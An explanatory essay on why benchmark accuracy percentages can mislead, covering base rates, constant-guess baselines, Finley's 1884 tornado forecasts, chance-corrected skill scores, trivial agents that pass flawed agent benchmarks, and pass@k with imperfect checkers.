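# Why a single benchmark score out of 100 percent can mislead about whether a class of tasks is solved

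## What does a score out of 100 say, and what could "solved" mean?

Researchers measure what artificial intelligence (AI) systems can do with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with a rule for scoring the answers. The items may be multiple-choice questions, programming jobs, puzzles, or requests a scientist might send to a colleague. The usual summary is accuracy, the percentage of items the system answered correctly. Companies publish tables of these figures when they release a new model, and customers use them to choose between products. The Stanford researcher Reuel (2025), in *How do we know what AI can (and can't) do?*, noted that the European Union's AI Act mentions benchmarks as one way to decide whether a model poses a systemic risk. The percentage alone cannot show how much of a problem AI has solved, though readers often interpret it that way.

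A headline from June 2026 shows how the misreading happens. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had just published LifeSciBench, a benchmark of 750 research tasks in the life sciences. The technology news site Slashdot covered it under a headline that ended "Its Best Model Failed 63.9% of the Test" (Slashdot's *OpenAI Announces Benchmarks for AI Life Sciences Research*). That figure is correctly calculated from the 36.1 percent pass rate that OpenAI's *Introducing LifeSciBench* (2026) reports for GPT-Rosalind, a model the company built for life science work.

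The word "failed" is misleading because it suggests a licensing exam, where the examiners choose questions that a competent candidate should get right. OpenAI wanted hard questions. Its reviewers checked that every task needed judgment beyond memory or simple lookup, so the benchmark largely omits the routine work that fills much of a researcher's week. One Slashdot reader objected that a new benchmark ought to have a low pass rate, because otherwise nobody could see the next model improve. The same reader added that a benchmark the model passes 99.9 percent of the time would be easy to build but useless.

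The 36.1 percent score is a real result on 750 deliberately difficult tasks, but it does not estimate how much life science research an AI system can do, nor does the remaining 63.9 percent estimate how much it gets wrong.

### How graded answers become an average

Most research tasks have no answer key, so they are harder to grade than multiple-choice questions. OpenAI's *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind* includes one complete LifeSciBench task. In it, a team is developing a gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, an inherited muscle-wasting disease, and is about to meet the US drug regulator. The team hopes to win early approval based on a shortened muscle protein that the therapy produces in patients' muscles. The model receives results from a trial in 12 boys and has to find the weaknesses in the team's case.

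The grader uses a rubric, a list of what a good answer contains, with points for each item. This rubric has six criteria, worth 24, 22, 19, 15, 12 and 8 points. An answer earns 24 points for spotting faults in how the team measured the protein, 22 for explaining why more protein does not automatically mean that patients benefit, and 8 for noticing, among other things, that the trial was small.

A cut-off then turns points into a pass or a fail. Liu, Ho and colleagues set it at 70 percent of a task's points in *LifeSciBench*, the paper that describes the benchmark. An answer that meets only the three most valuable criteria of the gene therapy task gets 65 points and fails. If it also meets the 8-point criterion, it gets 73 and passes. An answer that misses only the 22-point and 8-point criteria gets exactly 70 and passes, even though it doesn't explain why the protein might be a poor stand-in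 for patients' health, which was the main point of the question.

The last step is an average:

accuracy = (items passed ÷ items in the benchmark) × 100

Passing 271 of the 750 tasks would give 36.1 percent. (The models answered tasks more than once, so the published rate averages over repeated attempts as well as over tasks.)

The result depends heavily on the cut-off. Liu and colleagues also report the average share of points per task, which gives credit for partly correct answers. On that measure, the same answers from GPT-Rosalind score 57.6 percent, so a headline writer could just as truthfully have reported that the model earned well over half the points. On 109 tasks, the model passed less than a fifth of the time but still collected at least half the points, typically because it found relevant evidence and then missed a constraint or left a calculation unfinished.

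A percentage is therefore hard to use without its scoring rule. The results table in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September 2026 announcement of a newer general-purpose model, lists a LifeSciBench score of 60.3 percent without stating which measure it is. The score looks like a large gain in three months when compared with 36.1 percent, but a small one when compared with 57.6 percent. A footnote gives the test's name as "LifeSciBench Gold v1", so the items may have changed too.

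An average also depends on the mix of items. GPT-Rosalind passed 45.1 percent of the tasks that consisted of text alone, and 28.1 percent of those that came with data files, figures or web links. The second group makes up about 53 percent of the benchmark, and the overall score follows directly:

0.47 × 45.1 + 0.53 × 28.1 ≈ 36.1

If OpenAI's experts had written four text-only tasks for every task with files, the same model would have scored about 41.7 percent.

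### What 70 percent means exactly

Suppose a system scores 70 percent on a benchmark of 200 items, with one attempt at each. Then 140 of its answers passed. The score is the share of these items that the system got right under a particular grading rule, number of attempts and test setup. Changing any of these conditions can change the score a lot.

The effect of allowing more attempts is the easiest to see. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0 percent of tasks in one attempt and 99.2 percent within four on SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out a program's logic without its source code.

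The setup can matter even more. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small game-like puzzles in which the player has to discover the rules and the goal without instructions. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, gives the model two scores that differ because of the harness, the software that connects the model to the test. The model scored 62.7 percent with the standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep, and 99.9 percent with one that also preserves its hidden reasoning from one request to the next. ARC Prize now publishes both figures because the lower one compares models on equal terms and the higher one shows what a model can do with its developer's own features. OpenAI's table lists only the 99.9 percent, with a footnote about the harness. LifeSciBench allowed one request and one final answer, with free use of the internet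 but no chance to ask what the scientist meant. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that real use nearly always involves some back and forth.

A score also depends on which questions the benchmark includes. *New Report* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", which is performance on the questions in the benchmark, from "generalized accuracy", which is performance across the wider universe of similar questions. Estimating generalized accuracy requires treating the benchmark as a sample, which adds uncertainty. NIST found pairs of models that may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but show no significant difference in generalized accuracy.

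Even generalized accuracy covers only similar questions, and readers tend to want to know something much broader. When the AI company Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025, it listed a score of 87 percent under "graduate-level reasoning." The score came from GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Reuel pointed out that one person might conclude from the score that the model can write a research paper, and another that it can help with high school homework. She also doubted that GPQA was a good indicator of graduate-level reasoning. This is a doubt about its construct validity, or how well a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure.

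### What a bare percentage leaves out

A percentage alone can mislead, as two examples from medicine show. If a new treatment worked for half of the patients with a cancer that almost nobody survives, oncologists would rightly call it a triumph, even though 50 percent is a failing grade in most schools. A blood test for a rare disease might give the right result 90 percent of the time. If fewer than 10 percent of the patients tested have the disease, a clinic could be right more often by telling every patient they are healthy, though it would never find anyone who is sick.

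The clinic in that example is making a constant guess, which means it gives the same answer every time. How often a constant guess is right depends on the base rate, which is how common the outcome is among the people tested (doctors call it prevalence). The rarer the disease, the more often "healthy" is right. To interpret the 90 percent, a reader needs the base rate and the score that somebody with no skill would get. The same kind of comparison makes the cancer treatment look so good, since almost nobody survives without it.

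The score someone could get by guessing varies widely between benchmarks. Another Slashdot reader joked that scientists should reverse the answers from OpenAI's model, which would then be correct 63.9 percent of the time. This would work with yes-or-no questions, where 36.1 percent is worse than tossing a coin. But a critique of a gene therapy trial has no opposite, and someone guessing at LifeSciBench would presumably pass almost none of it, so 36.1 percent is much more impressive there than on a true-or-false quiz.

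Accuracy also counts every error the same, however serious its consequences. If a blood test misses a disease, the patient may die, while a false alarm may lead to a few anxious days and a second test.

A bare percentage also lacks a human baseline, which is the measured performance of a stated group of people on the same items under stated conditions. ARC Prize built one for ARC-AGI-3 by testing about 500 members of the public, whom it did not select for skill at puzzles. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the players who finished. Liu and colleagues tested five AI systems on LifeSciBench but report no scores for people. A third Slashdot reader rightly asked whether the comparison would be with a new biology graduate or a mid-career researcher, and whether the work would take that person a day, a week or a month.

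Finally, readers need to know the ceiling, the highest score a flawless system could get. The ceiling is below 100 percent if some items are faulty or impossible.

### Four senses of "solved"

When people call a class of tasks solved, they may mean, as an engineer would, that errors are rarer than some tolerance, which somebody has to state. If an answer below the cut-off counts as an error on LifeSciBench, the error rate is 63.9 percent, which is above any plausible tolerance.

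"Solved" can also mean that the system does at least as well as the people who do the task now. GPT-6 Astra has reached that standard on ARC-AGI-3 when compared with the general public. With the more generous harness, it needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels. For the gene therapy task, the right comparison would be with experienced drug developers. Without their scores on the same tasks, we can't tell whether GPT-Rosalind's 36.1 percent is better or worse than theirs.

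A more practical meaning of "solved" could be that the system is good enough to use, given its errors. The reader who asked about human performance gave a rough example in which a model does a week's worth of tasks and gets 36 percent right, producing about 14 hours of useful work. The model saves time if a scientist needs 10 hours to find out which parts are right, but wastes time if checking takes 20. This calculation assumes that all tasks take equally long, but even without that assumption, a tool with the same score can be useful or useless. OpenAI itself warns against treating LifeSciBench results as a direct measure of research impact, and writes that finding out whether AI speeds up discovery will take studies in working research settings.

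Finally, people sometimes mean only that the benchmark is saturated, with the best systems scoring so close to the ceiling that the test can no longer separate them. LifeSciBench was far from saturated in June 2026, when none of the five models produced a single passing answer on 171 of the tasks. ARC-AGI-3 is now saturated, at least with the more generous harness. ARC Prize said at the benchmark's launch that saturating it would not prove the arrival of artificial general intelligence, which the organisation defines as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

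A system can meet one of these standards and miss another. Suppose pharmacy clerks misread 3 handwritten prescriptions in every 1,000, and a new program misreads 1. The program is more accurate than the clerks, but if the pharmacy tolerates at most 1 error in 10,000, it still makes ten times as many errors as the pharmacy allows. Whether the pharmacy should use it anyway may depend on whether a pharmacist checks each label before the medicine goes out.

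A model can also get a perfect score on one version of a benchmark and a much lower score on another. GPT-6 Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that models might have seen those flaws before, so it built a second version from 20 flaws of the previous three months, on which the model scored 39.0 percent. The newer flaws may also be harder to exploit, and OpenAI cautions that some may be impossible to exploit under the test's rules. Still, a reader who saw only the first score would have had no reason to expect such a low score on the second version.

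## How can a 90 percent accurate test be worse than a constant guess?

Suppose 10,000 people take a blood test for a rare cancer, and 100 of them have it. The base rate is then 1 percent. The test detects 90 percent of the people who have the cancer, a share that doctors call its sensitivity. It correctly clears 90 percent of the people who don't, which is its specificity. These figures determine how many people fall into each of four groups:

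| | Has the cancer | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive result | 90 | 990 | 1,080 |
| Negative result | 10 | 8,910 | 8,920 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The test is right about 9,000 of the 10,000 people, the 90 whose cancer it detects and the 8,910 healthy people it clears, so its accuracy is 90 percent. A clinic that skipped the test and told everyone they were healthy would be right about 9,900 people, or 99 percent.

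The test loses because of its 990 false alarms. It gets only one healthy person in ten wrong, but there are 99 healthy people for every sick one, so false alarms outnumber detections by 11 to 1. Someone who has just tested positive will care most about the positive predictive value, the share of positive results that are correct:

positive predictive value = 90 ÷ (90 + 990) ≈ 8.3 percent

Now suppose a specialist clinic gives the same test to 10,000 people whose doctors already suspected cancer, and 3,000 of them have it. The test finds 2,700 of the cancers and misses 300. It clears 6,300 healthy people and alarms 700. Its accuracy is still 90 percent, but telling everyone they are healthy is now right only 70 percent of the time. The positive predictive value is 2,700 ÷ 3,400, or 79 percent. Only the people taking the test have changed. (In practice the sensitivity might change too, since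 doctors tend to refer people with more advanced disease, which is easier to detect.)

At a base rate of 10 percent, the test and the constant guess are equally accurate. Among 10,000 people, the test would produce 900 detections and 900 false alarms, so half of its positive results would be correct. A clinic that switches from calling everyone healthy to using the test gains one right answer for every detection and loses one for every false alarm. The test is therefore more accurate than that constant guess only if more than half of its positive results are correct. The same rule applies to any system that gives yes-or-no answers.

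### Why the less accurate test is still informative

A constant guess leaves each person's chance of having the cancer at 1 in 100. A positive test result raises it to 1 in 12, and a negative result lowers it to 1 in 892. If the clinic sent the 1,080 people with positive results for a scan, 90 of the 100 people with cancer would be among them, while 1,080 people picked at random would include about 11. Whether that is worth 990 unnecessary scans depends on how bad a missed cancer is compared with a false alarm.

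Statisticians measure how informative a positive result is with the likelihood ratio, which compares how often sick people and healthy people test positive:

likelihood ratio = sensitivity ÷ (1 − specificity) = 0.9 ÷ 0.1 = 9

A positive result multiplies the odds of disease by 9. In the general population the odds start at 1 to 99, so a positive result raises them to 9 to 99, or 1 to 11. In the specialist clinic they start at 3 to 7 and rise to 27 to 7, which is the 79 percent probability given earlier.

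By the same arithmetic, a test's positive results are more often right than wrong only if its likelihood ratio exceeds the odds against disease. At a base rate of 1 percent, those odds are 99 to 1, so the ratio has to exceed 99. A test with 90 percent sensitivity would need a specificity above 99.1 percent.

### Sergeant Finley's tornado forecasts

Meteorologists argued about this problem in the 1880s, and Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, reconstructed the dispute. John Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, ran an experiment in the spring of 1884. Usually twice a day, he forecast for each of 18 districts in the central and eastern United States whether or not conditions favoured tornadoes. Over three months that came to 2,803 forecasts:

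| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finley forecast a tornado | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| Finley forecast no tornado | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley published the percentage of forecasts that came true, which over the whole period was (28 + 2,680) ÷ 2,803, or 96.6 percent. Two months later, the geologist G. K. Gilbert replied in the same journal that someone who never forecast a tornado would have been right 2,752 times, or 98.2 percent of the time. Gilbert thought Finley's "serious fallacy" was to treat forecasts of "tornado" and "no tornado" as equally difficult.

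Finley lost to the constant guess for the same reason as the blood test, since only 28 of his 100 tornado warnings came true. But his forecasts were still informative. Tornadoes appeared after 28 percent of his warnings, and after only 0.9 percent of his forecasts of no tornado. His likelihood ratio was about 21, more than twice that of the blood test. That looks remarkable for 1884, but his 96.6 percent accuracy doesn't reflect it, because almost any forecaster who rarely predicted tornadoes would have scored about as well.

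### Three ways to take out luck

Gilbert wanted a score that gave credit only for skill. He asked how many tornadoes Finley would have caught by handing out his 100 warnings at random. Tornadoes occurred on 51 of the 2,803 occasions, so the answer is 100 × 51 ÷ 2,803, or about 1.82. Gilbert counted the occasions on which Finley forecast a tornado or one occurred, and took the share that were hits, after removing the lucky hits from both numbers:

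Gilbert's score = (28 − 1.82) ÷ (28 + 72 + 23 − 1.82) ≈ 0.216

The philosopher and logician Charles Sanders Peirce proposed a different score in the journal *Science* that November. He imagined that an infallible forecaster had made some of the predictions and that someone guessing at random had made the rest. The infallible forecaster's share is then the measure of skill. It equals the share of tornadoes that Finley caught, minus the share of quiet occasions on which he raised a false alarm:

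Peirce's score = 28 ÷ 51 − 72 ÷ 2,752 ≈ 0.549 − 0.026 = 0.523

This is the same as sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which medical researchers now call Youden's index.

Meteorologists name a third score after Paul Heidke, who proposed it in 1926, although Murphy found that the mathematician M. H. Doolittle had derived it in 1888. It starts from accuracy. Someone who issued 100 tornado warnings at random would get about 2,655.6 of the 2,803 forecasts right, nearly all of them on quiet occasions. Finley got 2,708 right:

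Heidke's score = (2,708 − 2,655.6) ÷ (2,803 − 2,655.6) ≈ 0.355

For yes-or-no judgements, this is identical to Cohen's kappa, which measures how far two people's ratings agree beyond chance. A perfect forecaster gets 1 on all three scores, and one who always makes the same forecast gets 0.

Finley's skill was 0.22, 0.36 or 0.52, depending on the score used. The first two, Gilbert's and Heidke's, differ less than they seem to. Both take Finley's 26.18 hits beyond the number expected by chance, then divide that figure by itself plus a penalty for errors. Gilbert's penalty is all 95 of Finley's errors, and Heidke's is half of them. As a result, the two scores always rank forecasters in the same order.

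Peirce's score can rank forecasts differently. It divides the 72 false alarms by 2,752 quiet occasions, so each one barely lowers the score. *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a page by the Australian weather research centre CAWCR, explains that for this reason the score is close to the plain share of events detected when events are rare. If Finley had caught 10 more tornadoes but raised 200 more false alarms, his Peirce score would have risen from 0.52 to 0.65, while his Heidke score would have fallen from 0.36 to 0.19. Which set of forecasts is better depends on whether catching one more tornado is worth 20 more false alarms.

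The blood test has a Youden's index of 0.80 in both populations, because that index depends only on sensitivity and specificity. Its kappa also depends on how common the cancer is, rising from 0.14 when 1 percent of people have it to 0.77 when 30 percent do. A reader who sees only one of these numbers could easily mistake a measure of the test itself for a measure of how it performs in a particular group, or the reverse.

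Doolittle had little faith in the score he derived. He thought that removing the effect of chance from percentages that combine tornado and no-tornado forecasts "merely renders their worthlessness less apparent." In 1893, the German climatologist Wladimir Köppen also doubted that any single number could express the worth of a forecast. He preferred tables that list what weather followed each kind of prediction.

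Finley's problem has come back in AI research. Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026), in *BenchMarker*, tested whether AI models could spot badly written exam questions. They had 4,123 expert judgements, each about whether a question from a university-level exam broke a particular writing rule, and fewer than one in ten was a violation. Some of their results look like this:

| Method | Accuracy | Cohen's kappa |
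|---|---|---|
| Always answer "not flawed" | 93% | 0.00 |
| Gemma-3 27B, a language model | 93% | 0.02 |
| SAQUET, a tool made for checking exam questions | 93% | 0.48 |
| GPT-5, a language model | 87% | 0.30 |

Three of the four methods have the same accuracy, but one is a constant guess, another barely differs from it, and only SAQUET has real skill. SAQUET's developers tuned it on these exams, which probably helped. GPT-5 is less accurate than the constant guess but much better at finding flaws.

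### Correcting test scores for guessing

Peirce's idea of mixing perfect knowledge with pure luck also leads to the usual correction for guessing on multiple-choice tests. Suppose a model knows the answer to a share *k* of the questions and guesses the rest, with a chance *c* of guessing right. Its score *s* is then k + (1 − k) × c, and solving for *k* gives:

skill score = (s − c) ÷ (1 − c)

A score of 60 percent corresponds to a skill score of 20 percent on true-or-false questions, 47 percent with four options and 56 percent with ten. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 87 percent on GPQA, which has four options per question, so its skill score is about 83 percent. The correction lowers the scores of weak systems most and barely changes those near the top.

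The correction assumes that a model either can answer a question or guesses at random among all the options. A model that can rule out two of the four options on every question but has to guess between the other two will score 50 percent, which the formula converts to 33 percent. That score fairly credits partial knowledge, but it doesn't mean that the model could answer a third of the questions without guessing. A model that repeats popular myths can even score below zero, because it does worse than random guessing.

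AI researchers still use this formula. *MuseBench* (2026), a test of how well models understand audiovisual art, applies it question by question because its questions have different numbers of options. A right answer earns 1 point, and a wrong answer loses a third of a point when there are four options or a full point when there are two, so random guessing averages zero in both cases.

The score a guesser would get can be hard to work out when the question format is complicated. *CyberSOCEval* (2025) includes questions about malicious software with nine options, any number of which may be correct, and gives credit only for ticking exactly the right set. Someone who always ticks one option at random would get 4.3 percent of the questions right. Someone who randomly picks how many options to tick, and then which ones, would get only about 0.63 percent right. A score of 20 percent would be worse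 than guessing on a four-option test, but here it is more than four times what the better of these two guessers would get.

Some researchers measure the floor instead of calculating it. *CogArena* (2026), a benchmark in which AI systems take part in psychology experiments, includes a test of a script that presses a random valid key at every turn. The script averaged 31.31 points over 100 sessions, partly because the benchmark gives credit for reaching the end of an experiment, which the script always does. After a first run, the researchers tightened or replaced several scoring rules that random key presses had satisfied too easily.

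*Agent in a Bottle* (2026) measures what uninformative answers, such as an empty text or a confidence of exactly 50 percent, would score on each task, and what the correct answers would score. It then reports how much of the distance between those two scores a system covers, so a system that delivers nothing scores 0.

Systems that always give the same answer set another kind of floor. Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, asked 29 language models yes-or-no questions about words like "probably" and "might". One question might be whether something that will probably happen also might happen. Qwen3:0.6B, a very small model, scored 54.8 percent, a little better than a coin toss, by answering "yes" to nearly everything. It was right on about 94 percent of the questions where "yes" was correct and on less than 10 percent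 of those where "no" was.

To expose such habits, Hasan and colleagues score each model by the lower of its two accuracies, so a constant guess gets 0 and a coin toss gets 50 percent. Only 9 of the 29 models scored above 50 percent, and the best reached 67.5 percent. These results probably understate what the stronger models can do, because the researchers switched off step-by-step reasoning where possible.

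The measure is also stricter than it sounds, because a model can fall below the 50 percent line even when its answers carry information. GPT-5.4-mini leans heavily towards "no" and falls below the line because it was right on only 45.5 percent of the "yes" questions. But it was right on about 80 percent of the "no" questions, which gives it a Youden's index of 0.25.

### Answering without seeing the question

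The formula for guessing usually sets *c* at one divided by the number of options. That is too low if a model can work out the answer from the options alone. *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options* (2026) cites earlier work in which language models generally did better than chance without seeing the questions, and asks whether random guessing is the right comparison for them.

Balepur and colleagues gave three strong models only the answer options from 12 benchmarks and took a majority vote. On TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions, the vote was right on 83 percent of the items. That suggests a baseline so high that most scores on the benchmark would mean little.

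But a model can do this in two different ways. In one of their examples, the options are a soda can, Styrofoam plates, motor oil and medicine. A model might pick the soda can because it is the only drink, which is a superficial shortcut. Or it might infer that the missing question is about recycling, because the other three are hard to dispose of, and answer that question correctly. In the second case, the model has used the knowledge the question was meant to test.

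Balepur and colleagues therefore also had the models guess the missing question, and used another model to judge whether each guess matched the original. When they excluded the items with matching guesses, the share of TruthfulQA items that the models solved by a suspicious shortcut fell from 83 to 6 percent. The exact figure is uncertain, because the judging model's decisions matched those of human annotators only 82 percent of the time.

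A model may also recall a missing question from its options if it saw the item during training, and Balepur and colleagues found 47 percent of the TruthfulQA items online. So the true floor for TruthfulQA is unclear. It is probably well below 83 percent, but a reader who corrects only for random guessing may still give the models too much credit.

### Agents that score by doing nothing

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task in several steps, for example by looking things up in a database and changing records. Some agent benchmarks have a high floor for a reason other than guessing, which seems a minor problem here because an agent is unlikely to rebook a flight by luck.

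*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) examines τ-bench, which tests customer service agents for an airline and a shop. The benchmark judges many tasks by comparing the database after the conversation with what it should contain. Some customers ask for things the rules forbid, such as changes to a non-refundable ticket, and the agent should refuse. A correct refusal leaves the database unchanged, so this comparison can't distinguish it from an agent that never responds.

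An agent that did nothing passed 38 percent of the airline tasks and 6 percent of the shop tasks. An agent based on GPT-4o, then a leading model, passed 35 percent of the airline tasks. Another useless agent, which answered by printing all the data it had, passed 40 percent, because some tasks only require the reply to contain certain text.

The guessing formula, which would give the GPT-4o agent a skill score of about −5 percent, does not apply here. It assumes that luck is spread over all the questions, but the idle agent always passes the same 38 percent of tasks and always fails the others. The GPT-4o agent's total of 35 percent doesn't show how it did on the remaining 62 percent, which required some action. It completed 56 percent of those tasks if all its successes were among them, but none if it succeeded only on tasks that the idle agent also passes.

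Refusing an improper request is also a skill, and leaving those tasks out would mean not testing it. A better fix would be to check that the agent looked up the ticket and told the customer why it could not be changed.

*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) reports an even higher floor in a benchmark called ComtradeBench. Its tasks require an agent to download trade records from an unreliable source, remove the duplicates and submit a clean list. Two leading models each scored 97.5 out of 100, but a simple script with no language model scored 96.8.

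Zhang and colleagues traced this to two faults. First, the software around the models did most of the work, including repeating failed requests, removing duplicates and submitting the list. Second, the grader checked whether the submission looked right but didn't compare its records with the true ones. An empty list scored 0.648 out of 1 if the rest of the submission was in order, and a list of invented records scored 0.987, the same as the correct list.

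The team then had the models do the work themselves and compared their lists with the true records. The scores of eight models now ranged from 0.974 for Claude Fable 5 to zero for two older open models. When Zhang and colleagues corrected only one of the two faults, the results were still misleading. A better grader alone would still have scored the software's work, and the old grader would have missed many of the models' own mistakes.

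The best baseline is hard to choose in this case. The empty list is a fair baseline for no effort, but the script does the task well without a language model. A company that only wants clean trade records might reasonably use the script, while a researcher comparing models should treat its score of 96.8 as the zero point.

Benchmark developers can easily find such floors if they look for them. Zhu and colleagues recommend that every benchmark report the score of a trivial agent, such as one that does nothing. *Anchor* (2026), a benchmark built on business software, ran its grader on 300 tasks that no agent had worked on, and all of them scored zero.

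### A balanced test for an unbalanced world

Using equal numbers of "yes" and "no" cases prevents constant guesses from scoring well, because any constant guess then gets exactly 50 percent. But the score no longer reflects how common each kind of case is where people will use the system.

In *Euston*, Cheng, Dai and Sun (2026) trained a small language model, also called Euston, to detect false mathematical statements. They tested it on 200 true statements from research papers and 200 subtly altered versions that were false. Euston classified 63.75 percent correctly, up from 29.5 percent for the model it was built from.

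Cheng and colleagues calculate that roughly half of Euston's gain came from better judgement and half from learning to finish with an answer. The original model scored far below a coin toss because it ran out of space before giving a verdict on 38 percent of the statements, and each of those counted as wrong. When it did give a verdict, it was right 47.6 percent of the time, which is close to chance.

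Euston rejected 79 percent of the false statements and 51.5 percent of the true ones. Its likelihood ratio is therefore only 79 ÷ 51.5, or 1.53, compared with 9 for the blood test.

In published mathematics, false statements are much rarer than one in two. Cheng and colleagues considered a collection in which 1 percent of statements are wrong. For 10,000 statements, Euston's error rates would give this table:

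| | Statement is false | Statement is true | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euston flags it as false | 79 | about 5,099 | about 5,178 |
| Euston accepts it | 21 | about 4,801 | about 4,822 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only about 1.5 percent of the flags would be correct. Euston's accuracy would drop to about 49 percent, while a program that called every statement true would reach 99 percent.

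Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the balanced test is suitable for measuring whether a model can tell true statements from false ones, but not for predicting how useful it will be in practice. An unbalanced test can also mislead. The official version of the benchmark they used contains only false statements, so a program that always answered "false" would get a perfect score. On one part of that benchmark, which asks models to disprove the statements, Euston scored 86.9 percent and the original model 40.4 percent. Cheng and colleagues don't trust the difference, because a model can achieve it just by becoming more likely to judge statements false.

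A journal editor who used Euston to look for mistakes would have to check about 66 flagged statements to find one that was false, compared with about 100 if the editor checked statements at random. The flags would save some work, but the 21 errors that Euston accepted would remain among the unflagged statements.

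## Why can a treatment that works half the time be a great success?

Suppose half of the patients who take a new drug recover. That figure alone can't show whether the drug helps, because some of them might have recovered without it. Researchers also need a control group of similar patients who don't take the drug. They usually assign patients at random, so that the healthier ones don't all end up in the same group.

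The same 50 percent can then mean very different things:

| | Deadly cancer | Milder disease |
|---|---|---|
| Recover with the drug | 50% | 50% |
| Recover without it | 5% | 48% |
| Gain | 45 points | 2 points |
| Patients treated per extra recovery | about 2.2 | 50 |

Doctors call the last row the number needed to treat:

number needed to treat = 1 ÷ (recovery rate with treatment − recovery rate without it)

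The untreated recovery rate is the equivalent of the guesser's score on a multiple-choice test. The skill score formula then gives (50 − 5) ÷ (100 − 5), or 47 percent, for the cancer drug and (50 − 48) ÷ (100 − 48), or 4 percent, for the other. If the drugs harm nobody, each score is the share of patients the drug cured among those who would otherwise have stayed ill.

A small gain is also much harder to establish. With 100 patients in each group, chance alone can easily shift the difference between the groups by 10 points, which is enough to hide a 2-point gain but not a 45-point one. A trial would need nearly 10,000 patients in each group to have a good chance of detecting the 2-point gain.

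### When a failure does no harm

The cancer drug doesn't work for half of the patients who take it, but most of those patients are no worse off than if they had never taken it. Each error by the blood test for cancer, however, misleads someone. The test falsely alarmed 990 healthy people and falsely reassured 10 sick ones.

Suppose the drug also permanently damages the nerves of 10 patients in every 100. People with the deadly cancer might accept that risk for 45 extra recoveries. For the milder disease, the drug would injure five people for every extra person it cured.

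Trying a treatment that fails can also delay a better one. For example, an older drug might cure 70 percent of cancer patients who start it at once, but only 30 percent of those who start it three months late. If doctors try the new drug first, it cures 50 percent. Switching the rest to the old drug three months later cures 30 percent of them, which brings the total to 65 percent. The new drug is far better than nothing, but patients would do better to start with the old one.

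### Trying until something works

Even a very low success rate can be valuable if people can recognise a success and failures do little harm. A caretaker with 20 unlabelled keys has a 5 percent chance of picking the right one, but he knows when the door opens, and trying a wrong key takes only a few seconds. A 5 percent chance would be no use to someone choosing which of 20 wires to cut on a bomb.

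If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, it fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, all *k* of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one succeeds, which AI researchers call pass@k, is therefore:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

With a 5 percent success rate, the chance that at least one of 60 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.95^60, or about 95 percent. If p is the success rate, the first success takes 1 ÷ p attempts on average, which is 20 here, so at $10 an attempt a success would cost about $200. The chance that all *k* attempts succeed, pass^k, matters more for work that has to go right every time.

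Attempts are independent if the result of one doesn't change the odds of the next. The caretaker can do better than the formula gives by setting aside each key he has tried, because he is then certain to open the door within 20 tries. If he picked at random from the whole ring each time, his chance would be 64 percent. An AI system can also do worse than the formula gives, because a model that lacks a crucial idea may fail in the same way 60 times.

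An average score can't distinguish these cases. A model that scores 5 percent might have a 5 percent chance of solving each problem, so 60 attempts at each would solve about 95 percent of them. Or it might solve the same 5 problems in 100 every time and never solve the others, so 60 attempts would still solve only 5 percent.

Researchers can find out by running the model repeatedly on each problem. They can then estimate pass@k by calculating how often a random selection of *k* of those attempts would include a success. If one of three attempts succeeded, pass@1 is one third and pass@2 is two thirds, because two of the three possible pairs include the successful attempt.

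### What an imperfect checker does

Sixty attempts are little use if nobody can tell which one worked. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 50 are right, and a checker accepts all the right ones but also 5 percent of the wrong ones:

share of accepted answers that are right = 50 ÷ (50 + 0.05 × 950) ≈ 51 percent

This is the positive predictive value again, with right answers in place of cancers. More attempts would produce more accepted answers, but about half of them would still be wrong. If a question has no solution, 60 independent attempts have a 95 percent chance of getting at least one wrong answer past this checker. For 99 percent of the accepted answers to be right, the checker could accept only about 1 in every 1,900 wrong answers.

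AI companies have long combined repeated attempts with a checker. In early work on grade-school word problems, OpenAI trained a system to recognise its mistakes so it could keep trying until a solution worked. The system got 55 percent of the problems right, nearly twice the accuracy of a GPT-3 model trained on such problems without this method.

Research mathematics is much harder to check. The First Proof project tests AI systems on problems whose solutions mathematicians have found but not yet published. According to the news site The Sociable, leading models offered confident proofs for all 10 problems in the first round in early 2026, but experts found only two of the proofs sound. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that correctness in such specialised fields is hard to establish without experts.

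Models have improved since then. First Proof (2026) brought together 30 expert reviewers for the third round in October and took points off for wrong answers, so that a system scored better by giving no answer than a bad one. GPT-6 Astra solved 7 of the 10 problems for $36. ProofCouncil, a harness that uses the same model, solved 9 for $1,888. It cost about 52 times as much for two more solutions, but a mathematician who needs those two may still find that cheap.

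Lean is a programming language in which a computer can verify every step of a proof, which is a much stricter check than a quick human reading. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) uses it in a benchmark built from 68 unsolved conjectures, most of them posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean. A separate program then checks the whole proof from scratch and confirms that it addresses the exact statement and adds no assumptions.

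People still have to check that the Lean statement expresses the original conjecture, and Bloom reviewed the statements that software had translated. A model can also have a correct idea but fail because it can't write the argument in Lean. Such failures lower the success rate, but they don't let false proofs through.

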